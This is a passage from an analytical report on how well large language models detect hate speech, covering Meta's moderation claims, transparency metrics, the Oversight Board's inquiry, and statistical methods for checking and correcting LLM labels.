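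An average over all policy areas could also hide worse results on hate speech. Suppose people make 100 mistakes, 90 on scams and 10 on hate. If an LLM made 20% fewer mistakes on scams but 50% more on hate, it would make 72 + 15 = 87 mistakes, or 13% fewer overall. Meta's earlier results make it likely that some areas improved more than others. If the average includes sexual solicitation, where mistakes fell by over 60%, then the other areas must have improved by less than 13% on average, and some may have got worse. The average could also hide worse results in some languages.

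Meta's result also depends on which people it compared with the model. In the study by Umansky and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini beat crowd workers but not trained research assistants. An LLM that beats hurried contractors might likewise lose to specialists who know the language and the policy well.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deploying it. This is a sensible standard of correctness if the aim is to apply Meta's rules as its experts do. But if those reviewers also made some of the appeal decisions used for training, the model has the same advantage as a fine-tuned classifier tested on the dataset it was trained for.

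The choice of posts matters just as much, because a test on posts already waiting for review would contain far more violations than a random sample and would leave out any hate that neither filters nor users had flagged. A model could find 10% more of the violations in the review queue without reducing the number that never reach the queue.

The figures may also be out of date. Meta gave the same two numbers in June, around the time it told staff to switch from Gemini to Muse Spark. If they come from tests of the earlier model, they are weak evidence about the model Meta was using by November.

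Even complete answers to these questions would not show how LLMs compare with classifiers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) mentions a test in which LLMs beat both the company's existing automation and its human reviewers, but the task was to detect celebrity impersonation and the report gives no scores. For hate speech, the useful test would train an LLM and a new classifier on the same past decisions, then compare them on the same posts.

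### What transparency reports measure

Meta reported that its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct, was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. At the end of the first half of 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision therefore did not fall as LLMs took over about half of the review requests, and it probably rose on Instagram.

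This is some evidence against the claim that moderation had broken down, at least until June. But the figures combine all policy areas and languages, and they include removals by people and older automated systems as well as by LLMs. Precision can also rise when a platform removes fewer borderline posts. In January 2025, Meta said it would focus its automated detection on severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, instead of looking for every kind of violation.

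Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. The total was hundreds of billions of items, so that rate could still mean almost 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

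Prevalence figures are harder to interpret because they depend on how reviewers label a sample of content. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to changes in reviewer training and procedures, not to an increase in such content.

A similar problem may affect Meta's best published evidence that LLMs work at scale. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement. But in March 2026 Meta announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence and that the effects would appear in its next reports, so part of the fall could come from the change in measurement. If similar models both remove posts and measure what remains, any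 kind of violation they fail to detect would be missing from both the removal and prevalence figures.

For hate, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists five measures:

- how common hateful conduct is;
- how much content Meta acted on;
- what share of that content it found before users reported it;
- how much users appealed;
- how much Meta restored.

None of these figures measures precision or recall. The third, the proactive rate, most resembles recall, but it excludes hate that nobody found. If Meta acted on 100 hateful posts and found 95 of them before any user did, its proactive rate would be 95%, even if another 1,000 stayed online. The number of restored posts is a poor measure of wrongful removals because many people never appeal, and some appeals may be wrongly rejected.

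The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. The breakdown could help to test the employees' claim that Meta's models do worse outside English, though it leaves out most of the world's languages. If a platform reported a single error rate for all its automation, the figure would not show how LLMs compare with older classifiers, or how often the systems make mistakes on hate speech rather than spam.

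Such figures would be useful for other companies too. According to Bernard, TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI. In October 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated and crowdsourced systems work or are tested. Wallace quotes its warning that relying mainly on such systems during an election "remains an untested proposition".

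### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has asked for more evidence since the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the Board's co-chairs, welcomed possible benefits including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, and less exposure to disturbing material for human reviewers. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish test results showing how its models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

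On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into LLM moderation across the industry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks for public comments on how LLMs compare with existing systems based on classifiers and human reviewers, when a model should pass a post to a person, and how outsiders could audit these systems. It also asks about languages with little training data and about images, video and audio. The Board has had early, confidential access to the deployment of Meta's LLM system, so its report may include evidence that outside researchers can't get.

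In one submission, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, asks companies to account for three problems when they design, test and supervise LLM moderation. The first is context, including coded language and jokes or disclaimers that disguise hate. The second is that hate also appears in comments, usernames and audio. The third is inconsistent enforcement against accounts that have large followings and repeatedly spread hate.

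Its example of coded language is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The text on the video combines "6 million" with a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model that read only the text might miss the meaning, and one that flagged every juice box would also flag posts about packed lunches. A useful test of coded hate therefore needs both hateful and harmless uses of the same symbols.

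Groups concerned with free expression worry more about wrongful removals. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, published in July 2026 before the inquiry opened, York and McSherry (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation repeated the call for transparency that the organisation had made when platforms expanded automation early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They argue that accountability must keep pace with automation, and cite leaked Meta documents about errors by the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content. Those algorithms are older than current LLMs, so their error rates may not apply to LLMs, but the case shows that a platform can know about serious errors without publishing them.

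The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2025) describes human reviewers as vital for understanding context, but notes that their work is expensive, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. It warns that automated moderation can create new risks for marginalised communities, who are also frequent targets of hate speech. For these communities, separate figures for the hate speech a model misses and the harmless posts it removes would be more informative than an overall error rate.

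## When can a zero-shot judgement be trusted, and how is that checked?

An operator can trust a prompted LLM's labels once people have checked a sample of them on the posts the model will handle. A few hundred checked posts are enough to measure precision, but measuring recall can take tens of thousands because hate is rare. A model's stated confidence and agreement between several LLMs can help find doubtful posts, but neither can replace human checking.

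### What each use requires

How accurate a detector must be depends on what its mistakes cost.

| Use | Damage from a mistake | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | A harmless post disappears | Very high precision on live posts, in every language and dialect |
| Triage | Moderators waste time or never see a hateful post | Scores that rank hateful posts near the top |
| Labelling training data | The new classifier learns any mistake that recurs | Errors that follow no pattern |
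| Estimating how common hate is | The total comes out too high or too low | Known error rates, or a correction with human labels |
| Testing a research hypothesis | A difference between groups appears or disappears | Equal error rates in the groups, or a correction |

Automatic removal is the most demanding use. A platform that accepts one wrongful removal in 20 needs 95% precision, and no detector came close to that on random tweets while still finding most of the hate. Triage can tolerate far more false alarms. When an LLM labels training data, the pattern of its errors matters more than their number. A classifier can average out scattered mistakes, but if the LLM keeps flagging harmless posts that contain "you", the classifier will learn to do the same.

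A very accurate detector can still lead researchers to a false conclusion. Suppose 2% of the posts in each of two dialects are hateful, and an LLM catches 80% of the hateful posts in both. If it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts in one dialect and 6% in the other, the measured hate rates will be 3.6% and 7.5%. Speakers of the second dialect will appear about twice as hateful, even though the LLM labels 98% of posts correctly in the first dialect and 94% in the second.

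In *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, Lin and Zhang (2025) recommend letting an LLM decide the labels only when the data set is large, the task is simple and the researchers can tolerate errors. Otherwise, they would have it summarise texts and suggest labels, and leave the decisions to people. In their tests on newspaper reports of protests, GPT-4 did well on yes-or-no questions, such as whether police were present, but worse when it had to choose among many categories.

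### How many posts people need to check

To estimate a detector's precision to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, an operator needs to check 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.05² flagged posts, where *p* is the precision. This number is largest when *p* is 0.5, at 385 posts. If precision is likely to be around 90%, 139 posts are enough. Automatic removal calls for a narrower margin, and confirming a precision of 95% to within 1 point takes about 1,825 posts. The posts must be a random sample of the detector's flags on the live platform. An operator who wants a separate figure for each of ten languages needs ten samples.

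Estimating recall within the same 5-point margin requires about 385 hateful posts, including ones the detector missed. At a prevalence of 0.29%, finding that many in a random sample means reading about 133,000 posts, which would take about 1,330 hours at 100 posts an hour.

Reading a small sample of unflagged posts can't show that a detector catches most of the hate. If people read 1,000 of them and find no hate, they can conclude only that fewer than about 0.3% of unflagged posts are hateful. That limit is as high as the prevalence of hate on the whole platform, so the detector might still be missing more than half of the hate.

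Sampling posts by score reduces the number that people have to read. A classifier that needs little compute scores every post, and people read a larger share of the high-scoring posts than of the rest. Each hateful post they find is then weighted by the number of posts it represents. In the Twitter simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, the highest-scoring 7% of posts contained about 80% of the hateful ones. The table shows how much reading this ranking would avoid, assuming that the detector under test catches about half of the hateful posts in each part of the ranking.

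| Plan | Posts read | Hateful posts found |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 133,000 | 385 |
| 21,000 from the top 7% and 38,000 from the rest | 59,000 | 720 |
| Top 7% only | 11,600 | 385 |

The second plan still takes a lot of reading because only about 24 of the 720 hateful posts come from the lower 93%. On a platform with ten million posts, each of those 24 represents about 245 posts, while each hateful post from the top 7% represents 33, so a few more or fewer among the 24 would change the estimate considerably. If the detector caught all the high-scoring hate and none of the rest, the best split would require reading about 82,000 posts. If the ranking were better, with 95% of the hate in the top 2%, and the detector again caught half of each part, about 17,000 would be enough.

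The third plan is the cheapest, but it measures recall only among high-scoring posts, which leaves out a fifth of the hate speech. An operator who uses it should report that limitation.

Sampling by score works even if the scores are poor, as long as the operator knows each post's chance of selection and that chance is never zero. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) requires the same two conditions for its method of correcting LLM labels.

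### Correcting an estimate of how common hate is

A researcher who wants only a total can correct an LLM's count without making the LLM more accurate. The simplest method, prediction-powered inference, measures the LLM's net error on a random sample and subtracts it from the LLM's result for all posts.

Suppose an LLM flags 6.0% of a very large collection of posts as hateful. People check a random sample of 1,000 posts and judge 23 of them hateful, while the LLM flags 64. The LLM has 45 false alarms and 4 misses in this sample, so it overcounts by 41 posts, or 4.1 percentage points. The corrected estimate of the share of hateful posts in the collection is 6.0 − 4.1 = 1.9%.

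| Method | Estimate | Standard error, in points | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.3% | 0.47 | 1,000 |
| LLM with plain correction | 1.9% | 0.69 | 470 |
| LLM with tuned correction | 2.2% | 0.42 | 1,300 |

The plain correction removes the LLM's bias, but here its estimate is less certain than one from the human labels alone. The human-only estimate is uncertain because the number of hateful posts in the sample (23) depends on chance, while the corrected estimate is uncertain because the number of LLM mistakes (49) depends on chance. As a rough rule, the plain correction helps only if the LLM makes fewer mistakes than there are hateful posts. With 5 false alarms and 4 misses, the standard error would fall to 0.30 points, as low as with 2,500 human labels alone.

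The tuned version adjusts the weight given to the LLM's labels. It starts from the human rate and adds *λ* times the difference between the LLM's rate on all posts and its rate on the checked ones. Setting *λ* to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the LLM. For a very large collection, the best value is the covariance between the human and LLM labels divided by the variance of the LLM labels, which is 0.0175 / 0.0599 = 0.29 here. The estimate is then 2.3 + 0.29 × (6.0 − 6.4) = 2.2%. The LLM's labels improve the estimate only as much as 300 extra human labels would.

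The correction is less useful when hate speech is rarer. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a detector that catches 90% of hateful posts and flags 2% of harmless ones makes about seven mistakes for every hateful post. The plain correction would then have a standard error 2.6 times that of an estimate from the human labels alone. Even the tuned version would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 10%.

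### Correcting comparisons between groups

Besides measuring how much hate speech there is, researchers often want to know who posts it or whether it increased after an event. Egami and colleagues showed in a simulation that LLM labels can make such an analysis misleading even when they are 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Their solution, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with a corrected value before the analysis.

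1. Experts label a sample of posts, each chosen with a known probability *π*.
2. A model learns from these labels to predict the expert's answer from the LLM's label and other information about the post. The prediction for each post comes from a model trained on other posts.
3. For a post that no expert has read, the corrected value is simply the prediction.
4. For a post that an expert has read, the value is the prediction plus (expert label − prediction) / *π*.
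5. The researcher analyses these values as if they were labels.

Suppose the model predicts 0.30 for each post, and each post has a 5% chance of being selected for an expert to read. An unread post keeps the value 0.30, a post that the expert calls hateful gets 0.30 + 0.70/0.05 = 14.3, and one that the expert calls harmless gets 0.30 − 0.30/0.05 = −5.7. Individual values can fall outside the range 0 to 1, but their average is right. If only 10% of such posts are hateful, the values average 0.10, although the model predicted 0.30 for all of them. A poor LLM makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it in large samples.

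The method treats expert labels as correct, which is optimistic for hate speech. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adapts it for projects in which ordinary annotators label a sample and an expert reviews only part of that sample. The expert's decisions are used to correct the annotators' labels, which are then used to correct the LLM's. In most of the paper's simulations, annotators labelled 5,000 of 50,000 items and an expert reviewed about 1,250 of those. The expert can focus on items the annotators disagreed about, but must also review some they agreed on, in case both annotators were wrong.

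In these simulations and in tests on Wikipedia comments, the method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert labels alone, provided the annotators' labels contained useful information. The correct label is still whatever the expert would give, so the method can't settle a dispute over whose definition of hate to use.

### How often LLM labels change a study's conclusions

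Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers who use LLM labels would reach a wrong conclusion in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies, including three tasks on hate speech, and had 18 LLMs label the texts with several prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of LLM labels. They counted an LLM's result as wrong if it led to a different conclusion from the human labels.

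| Labels from | Found a false difference | Missed a real one | Reversed a real one | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of the error rate when there is no real difference and the error rate when there is one. Even the best model, GPT-4o, led to a wrong conclusion almost a third of the time.

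These errors are accidental, but a dishonest researcher could do far more damage by trying different models and prompts and reporting only the convenient result. At least one combination of model and prompt showed a difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination missed it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%.

High accuracy offered only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, a model with an F1 of 0.96 still produced wrong conclusions for 16% of the hypotheses. Results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%. Prompt style, such as whether worked examples were included, explained very little of the variation in risk.

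Baumann and colleagues tested LLMs from 2025 or earlier, so the exact risks may not apply to current models. They also counted two almost identical results as contradictory if one was statistically significant and the other was not. Their estimates remained largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

They also tested ways to reduce the risk. Using 100 random human labels alone produced false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected LLM labels. Confidence-driven inference, which resembles the tuned correction, lowered the rate to the intended 5%. But the corrected analyses missed many more real differences than the uncorrected ones, with miss rates up to 60 percentage points higher. With so few human labels, there is often too little data to tell whether a difference is real, even when the uncorrected analysis appears to give a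 clear answer.

Using 1,000 human labels and no LLM reduced the overall risk to about 20%, lower than with any method that used an LLM. This comparison favours the human labels because they also determined which conclusions counted as right, and the 1,000 could make up as much as 70% of a data set. A sample of 1,000 from millions of posts would not have the advantage of covering so much of the data.

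Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing models and prompts in advance, running several combinations and reporting every result. Batching posts can make these runs cheaper. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, found that putting up to 100 tweets in one prompt saved over 80% of the cost and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points for six of eight LLMs. The tweets were about content moderation, so a hate speech project would need to check whether batching lowers accuracy as little on its own posts.

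### Can an LLM take an annotator's place?

A project that normally pays three people to label each post might want to replace one of them with an LLM. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether this is justified, in which at least three people label 50 to 100 items.

1. It leaves out one person and compares that person's label and the LLM's with the labels from everyone else.
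2. It calculates how often the LLM matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the reverse is true.
3. It checks whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of LLM labels. The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts.
4. It repeats this for each person. The LLM passes if it wins at least half of the comparisons.

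At least one LLM passed on nine of the ten data sets tested, none of which concerned hate speech. The allowance lets an LLM pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it would replace.

A random sample may contain too little hate speech to test an LLM. At a prevalence of 0.29%, there is a 75% chance that 100 random posts contain none, in which case an LLM that never flagged anything would agree perfectly with careful annotators. The sample therefore needs far more hate speech than a random one would contain. Calderon and colleagues also offer a version of their test for unbalanced labels.

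The original test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is rare in large projects. The newer *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using panels of three labels per item. It replaces one human label in each panel with the LLM's and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. The LLM passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

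None of the 11 LLMs tested on Measuring Hate Speech passed, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3. Agreement was 0.53 among people and 0.51 in the best mixed panels, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's result was within the allowed margin, which extended down to about 0.48, but 300 comments were too few to rule out a larger drop. Its failure therefore doesn't show that it was a poor substitute. On ConvAbuse, a collection of abusive messages to chatbots, people agreed more (0.72), and both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna passed with their best prompts.

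Omar and colleagues say about 100 items are often enough for the test, but yes-or-no tasks like hate detection need more. In their simulations with 200 items, LLMs that were better than the human annotators passed 82% of the time when there were two labels and at least 98% of the time when there were four or more. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because an LLM that guesses at random can pass if the annotators are nearly random too.

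An LLM can pass on average and still match some groups of annotators poorly. On a data set about chatbot safety, four LLMs passed when all annotators were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Baumann and colleagues found that LLMs that passed the original test could still produce wrong conclusions when used to test hypotheses.

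When an LLM makes errors, it helps to know whether they come from the model or the task. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to separate the two on four education tasks. They had two graduate students label some of the items and attributed part of each model's errors to the task if the students made the same kind of error. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but the share attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models can't remove ambiguity from the task.

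That stability comes partly from their formula. If people's error rate is *h* and the model's is *m*, the part attributed to the task is *hm*/(*h* + *m*). If *h* is 20%, reducing *m* from 40% to 30% lowers that part only from 13.3% to 12%, whatever caused the improvement. The main results also rest on just 20 human-checked items per task. The advice is still sensible. If trained people make the same mistakes as the model, clarifying the guidelines will probably help more than buying a better model.

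### Agreement between models and stated confidence

Trusting a label whenever several LLMs agree on it would be much cheaper, and it would work well if their mistakes were independent. The next table shows what happens in a million posts, 2,900 of them hateful, if each of three LLMs catches 90% of the hateful posts and flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| Posts flagged by | Hateful | Harmless | Precision |
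|---|---|---|---|
| One LLM | 2,610 | 19,942 | 11.6% |
| All three, with independent errors | 2,114 | 8 | 99.6% |
| All three, sharing half of their false alarms | 2,114 | 9,972 | 17.5% |

If half of each model's false alarms are on posts that all three models wrongly flag, requiring all three to agree barely improves precision. Adding more models wouldn't help, because they would wrongly flag those posts too.

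LLMs share many errors. All seven that Yue and Vance tested flagged too many harmless comments containing "you". When all six detectors in the vote by Zhang and colleagues flagged a post, human annotators had still labelled it harmless 15% of the time, although some of those labels may be wrong. Models trained on similar web text are likely to learn similar associations, and one model's answers to different prompts will probably share even more mistakes.

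Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two LLMs label a post differently, at least one must be wrong, so the post is a good candidate for human review. When they agree, both may still be wrong, and an operator can estimate how often by having people check a sample of those posts.

A model's stated confidence has a similar weakness. In the tests by Casanova and colleagues, confidence stayed high even when the prompt contained the wrong definition of toxicity. Baumann and colleagues used these scores to choose which texts people should label, either by taking the least confident answers or by training a model to predict errors. Neither method made much difference compared with choosing at random.

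Confidence may still work better on a particular task. An operator can easily test this by sorting checked posts into high- and low-confidence groups and comparing the LLM's accuracy in each. About 80 posts per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60% accuracy. If accuracy is similar in both groups, confidence doesn't help determine when the LLM should leave the decision to a person.

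Abstention can also create too much work. If an LLM abstained on 5% of a million posts, people would have to read 50,000, about 17 times the number of hateful posts on the platform. Abstention makes more sense after a classifier has filtered out the lowest-scoring posts.

### Choosing a detector

The following procedure applies to both platforms and researchers, though some steps matter only to one of them.

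1. Write down the policy and the acceptable error rates for the intended use. Have at least three people label the same posts with it. If they rarely agree, rewrite the guidelines before testing any model.
2. Use 100 to 200 labelled posts to develop a prompt, as Lin and Zhang suggest, and a separate set to evaluate it. Choose posts by score so that both sets contain enough hate, and weight the evaluation results accordingly.
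3. Run the LLM on live posts and check about 385 of its flags. Measure recall by sampling according to a classifier's scores, at least among the high-scoring posts. If the results meet the requirements, a prompted LLM is good enough. It is usually the best starting point for a new topic, a changing policy or a language with few labelled posts.
4. If the LLM fails, read its mistakes. Where they come from a missing rule, such as whether political groups count as protected, add the rule and test again on new posts.
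5. If the mistakes continue and the policy is stable, label a few hundred posts or more and fine-tune a classifier. Compare it with the LLM on the same held-out posts. A small classifier is also the better choice when the platform needs a fine-grained score for every post at low cost.
6. Combine the two if neither is good enough alone. In a cascade, where the classifier filters posts for the LLM, people can review disagreements, any post that might be removed and a random sample of what the classifier discards.
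7. To estimate prevalence or compare groups, label a random sample even if the detector did well in earlier tests. Apply a correction, and use the human labels alone if the LLM doesn't make the result more precise. Report the results for every model and prompt tried.
8. Repeat the checks whenever the model, prompt, policy or batch size changes, and at regular intervals in between, because new topics and slang can make an old result out of date.
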